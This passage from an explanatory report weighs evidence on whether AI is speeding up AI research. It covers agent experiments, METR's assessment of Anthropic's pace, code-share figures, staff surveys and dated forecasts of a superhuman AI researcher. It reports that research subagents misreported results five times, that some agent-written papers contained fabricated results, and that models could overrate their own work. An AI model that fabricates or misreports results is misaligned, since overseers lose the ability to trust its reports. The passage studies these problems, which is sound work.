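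Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 20%, although the ordinary average is 28%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

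The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For the human baseline, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

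The people could not test and improve their ideas, whereas each team of agents had roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of so many attempts also overstates the agents' performance. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 points, the luckiest would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as support for dividing the work rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine those methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

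The gap between an agent's best and typical results can be large. In *ResearchGym* (2026), another test of AI research, agents averaged about 31 points on one task, while the best of three runs scored 80. If a computer can score every attempt, a company can run an unreliable agent many times and keep the best result. Otherwise, a person has to read through the attempts to find a good one.

The two projects had different results on how much agents benefit from being given a starting direction. In the weak-to-strong project, agents made much less progress without different starting points, because they all settled on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues found no improvement in 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea over 30 runs that did not. Assigning five agents different human ideas did not help either.

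Their last experiment came closest to AI building its own successor. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model by the ECI. After 60 hours and over 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. However, the agent had optimised for that audit, whereas Anthropic's training also had to deal with many other problems. People also decided which faults to fix and how to measure them.

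### Two questions without an automatic score

Much research has no score to improve, so someone has to judge whether the result is good. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but such reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that a new committee would reject about half of the papers the conference had accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

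In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike those it was built to handle. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 for their own use of AI, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

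The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both authors thought that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and when early experiments failed, they gave up the ambitious ideas too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of ways to detect unfamiliar data and concluded that no such method could work, which the author who reviewed the paper called "highly non-scientific".

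The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped a lot with those of the human experts. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made many of the same mistakes but used up its budget in just over two days.

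Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

The study also has no human baseline with the same deadline. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. A good researcher with six days might also have failed to write a paper worth publishing, so the rejections don't show that the agents did worse than a person would have. But the agents' mistakes do suggest poor judgement. A competent researcher would probably not conclude that something is impossible after a few failed attempts, with most of the budget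 left.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found similar weaknesses when it tested three agents in 13 areas of computer science. Experiments were the weakest part of the agents' papers, and some papers contained fabricated results. Kirgis and colleagues found no fabrication in their agents' final papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

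### Why the same model succeeded and failed

Claude Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers' ideas in Chen and colleagues' study but wrote two clearly inadequate papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The difference between the tasks most likely explains this. When a benchmark scores every attempt, an agent finds out that an idea is bad after half an hour on one chip. In open-ended research, it has to work out whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because the test was poor, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study repeatedly got this wrong.

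How much this matters for the pace of AI progress depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, tests with clear scores are a good guide to how well AI can do most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. But even incremental work requires someone to decide what to measure, and a model can improve on a benchmark without becoming more useful.

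### From a faster kernel to a finished product

AI can make a real improvement to one part of a project and still have little effect on the whole project. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, is a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test selects the best versions. It made one kernel, a small routine that chips run repeatedly during training, 23% faster on average. Google used the improvement to train its Gemini models, and total training time fell by 1%.

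By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving on a three-month run is less than a day. That is still worthwhile because large runs are very expensive, but it barely changes how soon the next model arrives.

Software development shows a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Producing a release also requires deciding what to build, testing it and making sure it works with everything else. Some of the additional code may also have been unnecessary. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish their tasks.

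Software can also pass automatic tests without being ready for use. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a requested change on their own, but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a person had to finish the work. Newer models may do better, but tests that check only whether the code runs would not measure that improvement.

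### Choosing what to work on, and the pace of a laboratory

People chose the problem in all of these tests. Anthropic has tried to measure a smaller judgement, choosing the next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, judged whose choice was better. It rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

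Anthropic selected these moments because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were like the bad ones. The test shows improvement, but only within investigations that a person had already decided to pursue.

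Even a perfect trial of individual tasks could misjudge the effect of AI on a whole laboratory. Suppose AI doubles the number of code changes everyone submits, and reviewers fall behind. Changes written with and without AI wait in the same queue, so comparing them does not reveal the delay, and the trial overstates the benefit. The trial would understate the benefit if an engineer used AI to build a tool that sped up all her colleagues, because tasks done without AI would get faster too.

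To avoid these problems, an experiment would have to compare whole laboratories, some with AI and some without, for months or years. But there are only a handful of frontier companies, and none is likely to give up AI for a year. Evidence on the pace of a whole laboratory therefore has to come mostly from the companies' own records.

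## Measurements inside AI companies

People outside a frontier laboratory usually have to judge its pace from the models it releases and what it says about itself. In 2026, Anthropic let METR look at some of its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, provides the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up a whole research programme. However, Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version.

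### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's work from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures for training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, according to the list Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, thezvi. They also read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

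METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of those who worked on the project came to this view, though there was some disagreement. They considered a clear acceleration surprising in principle, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on growing compute.

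The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three unreleased models strengthened the trend. The Indian Express reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October.

METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which is different from doing 80% of the research. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without the extra AI help the pace would be 1.2, so that help makes Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast as they otherwise would.

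METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### Two slopes

To measure the acceleration, METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. A simple way to write such a trend is

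$$y(t) = a + b\,t + (m-1)\,b\,\max(0,\; t-t_0),$$

where $y$ is the score of a new model at time $t$, $t_0$ is the date of the break, $b$ is the number of points gained per year before it, and $m$ is how many times steeper the line is afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's page of short posts, puts the later slope in METR's chart at about 29 points a year. With $m$ at 1.9, the earlier slope was about 15.

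This ratio is hard to estimate because a company trains only a few leading models a year. Anthropic did a similar calculation in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was its newest model. A break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a ratio of 1.86, but moving the break to the next Opus model, released about two months later, gave 4.28. Later data make the estimate steadier. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Most versions gave a figure near 2, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a full range of 1.1 to 2.9.

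The unreleased models also affect the result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. However, dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models, and suspects that each pair shares the same pretraining. If so, the measurements within each pair partly repeat each other, and the four models add less evidence than four unrelated models would.

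### Faster growth in compute, or a larger step

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, and it is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more training compute every year, but that growth had already contributed to the earlier slope. If compute multiplies by the same factor each year, it adds roughly the same number of points each year and the line stays straight. Compute would have to start growing faster to make the line steeper.

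Toby Ord raised a different possibility, according to an account of the assessment by Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds the line is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

Compute can cause such a jump even if its long-run growth never changes. Suppose software normally adds 8 points a year and compute adds 7. A company trains models of the same size for a while, then makes two years' worth of compute increases at once. That year it gains 8 points from software and 14 from compute, for a total of 22, almost 1.5 times the usual 15. METR's finding about compute therefore does not by itself answer Ord.

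The scores from spring 2026 somewhat support his reading. Anthropic estimates that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, while Claude Opus 4.7, a later release, was only about 1 point above it. Subtracting 5.8 points from a year's gain of 29 leaves about 23, which is roughly 1.5 times the old rate. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits METR's data well. A jump alone does not explain the scores, and METR argues against that explanation in its assessment.

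| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| dprkay's fit, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Ord's reading, allowing for the larger Mythos run | 1.4 |
| METR's data with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

The two figures of 1.4 were calculated in different ways, in response to different objections. All five estimates show some acceleration, but the differences between them matter. At 1.4 times the old pace, two years' worth of progress takes about 17 months. At 1.9 times, it takes just over 12.

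### Whether Anthropic was catching up

The last row of the table reflects a problem with the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less than they did.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this objection more specific in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody attributed that change to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist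 suggests that this may be the same improvement, from large-scale training of reasoning models, reaching Anthropic a year later.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept the pace high since. According to Rodriguez, METR considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. OpenAI's faster trend weakens that argument because it also lasted, apparently without much help from agents at first. On the other hand, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so if reasoning explains the later change, Anthropic took about eight months to get the full benefit.

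The timing also fits METR's explanation, since Claude became able to write code by itself for hours around the time the slope changed. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. But a company that trains its first large reasoning models will also get better coding agents, so the timing fits both explanations.

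The scores of public models do not settle the matter either. The best public ECI score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Epoch AI found that progress on three of the four measures it examined, including the ECI, had sped up relative to a single straight-line trend from 2023 onward. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted these three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

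For most of the year after October 2025, the public scores showed no second acceleration. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 may be the beginning of one. The top score rose about 19 points a year from GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, to Fable 5.2, but that rate depends heavily on one model. Unreleased models could also be well ahead of public ones. Karthik Tadepalli, whose growth model appeared earlier, tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the exercise convinced him that the result was right.

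### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

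Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in reply to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the figure of 2 more seriously. It also admits that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

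The three main findings therefore have different amounts of public support. Readers can examine the change in slope and decide between 1.4 and 1.9. They have much less information for judging the 80% share, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. The analysis of bottlenecks is also largely missing.

Anthropic had conflicting incentives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like evidence of rapid progress. But it had also promised stricter safety measures if AI made its research fast enough, which gave it a reason to prefer a lower figure. In either case, an independent assessment with broad access is more credible than the company's own.

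### Tasks with clear answers

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified" tasks because the AECI covers only work that is easy to grade. The controlled tests showed that an agent can excel when every attempt gets a score and still do poor open-ended research. Anthropic's models may therefore have improved less than their scores suggest at messy work, such as deciding which research problem matters.

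The index can also understate progress. METR notes that mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A model that scores near the maximum on a test may still be getting better at harder problems than the test contains.

METR's own time horizon would be a useful second measure, because it uses longer tasks and a different scale. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated from METR's January 2026 update that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the companies' compute. Anthropic later put the doubling time at roughly four months, or about eightfold growth a year.

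The measure becomes unreliable at long horizons, where it would be most useful. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of over 20 hours because METR had limited data. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

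The relationship Ho and colleagues found between the ECI and the time horizon suggests how large the gap has become. At the old pace, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would grow 7.6-fold in a year, to about 37 hours. At twice that pace, it would grow 58-fold ($7.6^2$), to about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. These are extrapolations, and the AECI may not follow the same relationship. Although the two results are far apart, METR's tasks are too short to distinguish them.

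### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024.

Together, these two figures show that most of Claude's code is additional, rather than a replacement for four fifths of what engineers used to write. If engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added seven times that amount, the total would be eight times as large and Claude's share would be 87.5%. The value of the extra code to research depends on what it does.

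Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much the eightfold increase raised research output. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, then applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

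He applies Amdahl's law in reverse. If an engineer spends half her time on coding and half on other work, and needs both in fixed proportions, even instant coding would let her finish only twice as many projects and so produce twice as much code. If she produces eight times as much, either AI has also helped with her other work or she now writes more code for each project.

The second possibility makes the result doubtful. A reader who commented on Kwa's note described how this can happen. AI makes it easy for a team to try out more product ideas in code, but the team finds good ideas about as often as before. The extra code usefully replaces some discussion and planning, but an eightfold increase in code is then a poor measure of the increase in good ideas.

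### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research itself. It uses the AL0 to AL5 scale described at the beginning. The share of work at AL4, where Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

This is a rapid change, but Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and they could overrate their own work. The index also tracks who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of $1/0.74$, or 1.35. Doubling the pace would also require large gains in the rest of the work.

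METR's interviews suggest that most of the acceleration comes from such gains. Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly helps people do research and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that those contributions would soon matter more. A researcher who gets help with every step of an experiment may save a lot of time without any of the work counting as AL4. Research can therefore speed up a lot even when the share of AI-led work is low. A rising share may not make research much faster if people spend the time they save supervising the AI.

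### What staff say about their own productivity

Self-reported gains in output from AI have risen quickly at Anthropic. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a discussion of an earlier system card in which heavy users reported a median output 2 times what it would be without AI. The median in the March 2026 poll was about 4 times. By October, users of the best internal model reported an average of about 12 times, roughly double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

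METR treats the 12 as very weak evidence. It came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which people answered with little effort, and it describes individuals rather than the company. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it had similar doubts about a survey of Anthropic's staff because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

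The wording of a question can change the answer a lot. In a separate survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked people both how much faster they worked and how much more valuable their work had become. The median was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. The two can differ because someone might use AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, but need only two of them. Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

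A twelvefold gain per person would still be consistent with a doubled pace, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra divides progress into two sources, compute and software. If they contribute equally and compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software already contributed two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

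If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra suggests it would be about 10 times as much after several months. Her figure describes researchers who do everything ten times as fast, which would help more than hiring ten times as many people.

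The match with the staff's 12 is only suggestive, because Cotra assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, and a different weight for compute would change her answer considerably. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's assessment, cites another group's model, which seems to require labour to speed up about 8 times for progress to double. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic expected to need a survey result of 40. If staff overestimate their gains as much as the programmers in METR's first trial did, either the calculation is wrong somewhere or AI has not doubled the pace of progress.

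### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its paper *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge that it had reached the goal, and no outside group has examined its records as METR examined Anthropic's.

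The system still needs a good deal of help. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of even the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A human intern may need similar help, and brief advice can save a long task from failure. But a person has to notice when the agent needs advice, which limits how many agents one researcher can supervise.

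Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat during 2026, even though its benchmark scores kept rising. This is a strong reason not to treat the benchmarks as a measure of AI's ability to do research independently. His reading conflicts less with METR's finding than it seems to, because Anthropic's acceleration apparently comes mostly from people working with AI. The two findings also concern different companies, and OpenAI has published no comparable estimate of how much faster its models are improving.

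### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of voluntary safety commitments, contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it is plausible that AI, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is the cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

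In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, so the statement was accurate but gave little idea of how close the company was to 2. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

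The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that on 26 October Anthropic published its registration statement, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. In the first week of November, Cotra quoted a statement in the company's filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

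According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it has now crossed the threshold. The company based this on both its current pace and the models it expects to have next, which the policy allows because it counts expected progress. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and does not show that measured research speed has exactly doubled. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

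Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If that was a slow period for Anthropic, the ratio under the policy could be lower than METR's. Cotra nevertheless concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met the conditions. McCandlish has promised a report on the speed of progress and on where the company stands under its policy.

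### A doubled pace with growing inputs

Crossing the threshold would not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's inputs have also been growing quickly. KJZZ reports that its revenue rose by 1,300% in the first half of 2026, to $16.3 billion. That growth helps pay for chips, including those that run research agents. METR's finding about compute covers only training, so the faster pace may still have depended on spending more to run agents.

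If a company's AI becomes twice as productive per chip in a year and the company assigns twice as many chips to agents, its research labour rises fourfold. If the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, the pace doubles. With the same number of chips, the better AI would only double labour, and the pace would rise by about 40% instead of 100%.

A single ratio for one year also cannot show whether the pace is still rising. METR saw hints that some growth rates had recently risen again, and thinks further improvements could bring an even faster acceleration. But in a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself.

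Anthropic could test the loop directly by keeping its staff and chips fixed for several years. It is unlikely to do this while its revenue is growing this fast, but METR could get closer to an answer by repeating its assessment and publishing Anthropic's spending on running agents each time.

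## Expert surveys and dated forecasts

METR's assessment gives the pace of progress at one company over one year. It doesn't show when AI will be able to do all of the research, or how fast progress would be after that. People rely on expert judgement for these questions, often combined with a measured trend.

### Twenty-five researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven had written papers on the subject, eight came from conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or earlier participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

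Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over pieces of research and finally runs whole research cycles. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can produce any number of ideas. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had a similar problem when they tried open-ended research a year later.

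Participants at frontier companies mostly expected steady improvements to be enough, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics said their profession rewards scepticism, and one said people who raise the subject risk being thought crackpots. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company, and those companies have investors to impress. Interviews can't show how much of the split comes from better information and how much from who chooses to work where.

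Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that 23 of the 25 participants said automation could lead to an intelligence explosion. That figure counts everyone who thought an explosion possible, whether or not they expected one, and 16 of the interviews also contain technical doubts about explosive growth.

Even in a random sample, 20 out of 25 would be compatible with anything from about 59% to 93% of all such researchers, and Field and colleagues' sample was far from random. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, and people who think the subject important were presumably more willing to spend an hour on it. The interviews are useful for learning which arguments researchers find persuasive, but they are a poor guide to how many hold each view. They also took place before October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up.

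Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected models that can do AI research to be kept for internal use at the companies that build them, and only four expected a public release. If the first group is right, outside forecasters will increasingly work from old information.

### From a speed-up to a date

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the contributors, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The host of AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that separate numerical forecasts accompany the scenario.

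The takeoff forecast divides the path to superintelligence into stages. For each stage, the forecasters estimate how many years people would need without help from AI, and then divide by the expected speed-up. Since the speed-up grows during the stage, the division has to be done bit by bit:

$$T = \int_0^H \frac{dh}{m(h)},$$

where $H$ is the number of years that people alone would need, $h$ is how many of those years' worth of work is complete, and $m(h)$ is the speed-up at that point.

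The first stage runs from a "superhuman coder", which can do all the coding at an AI company, to a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the rest of the research as well. The forecasters thought people would need about four years for this, but that AI would make the work go 5 times as fast at the start of the stage and 25 times as fast at the end. If the speed-up stayed at 5, the stage would take $4/5$ of a year, or almost ten months. If it rises smoothly from 5 to 25, the first year's worth of work takes about two months, the fourth takes about 18 days, and the whole stage takes just under five months. The scenario puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, so the superhuman AI researcher follows in about August.

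Both inputs to this calculation are guesses. Nobody can observe how long people would take to build something that doesn't exist yet. If they would take eight years instead of four, the stage takes twice as long, and if bottlenecks also limit the speed-up to a factor of 5, it takes longer still.

These speed-ups also apply only to software progress, so they are not directly comparable with METR's doubling of overall progress. If software and compute each contribute half of progress, making software progress 5 times as fast makes overall progress 3 times as fast. The part of Anthropic's acceleration that METR attributes to AI, about 1.7 times overall, would then correspond to a software speed-up of about 2.4 times.

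### New methods and new dates

The AI Futures Project's later models simulate AI speeding up research continuously rather than in stages. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

That version used METR's time horizon to estimate how far AI was from automating all coding. By August 2026 the forecasters saw serious weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, because a speed-up of 1 means no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. Suppose AI now makes engineers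 3 times as fast, full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 33, and the remainder doubles every five months. The remainder has to grow from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings, or 20 months.

The new method changed their dates only slightly. Three months later METR's report changed them a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They now define it roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They reached this date by several methods:

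| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress can sustain its own acceleration | During 2027 |
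| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If those sources are wrong in the same direction, the dates will be too. However, the first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

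The February date is the least reliable. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026, so keeping only the runs that match means relying on a few unusual ones. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They don't yet know why their model was wrong.

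A surprise this large can also be a reason to doubt the measurement. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its effect would be a speed-up of about 1.2, which would have fit nearly everyone's model. The AI Futures team's comparison is conditional on METR being right, but a forecaster who thought 1.7 very unlikely in August should probably now estimate a little below 1.7.

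### Which event the date is for

Some other forecasts that seem to conflict with these are about different events. In The Decoder in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave one of the most demanding definitions, an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher by the AI Futures definition but not meet Clark's, if it kept people involved because they still contributed to the work.

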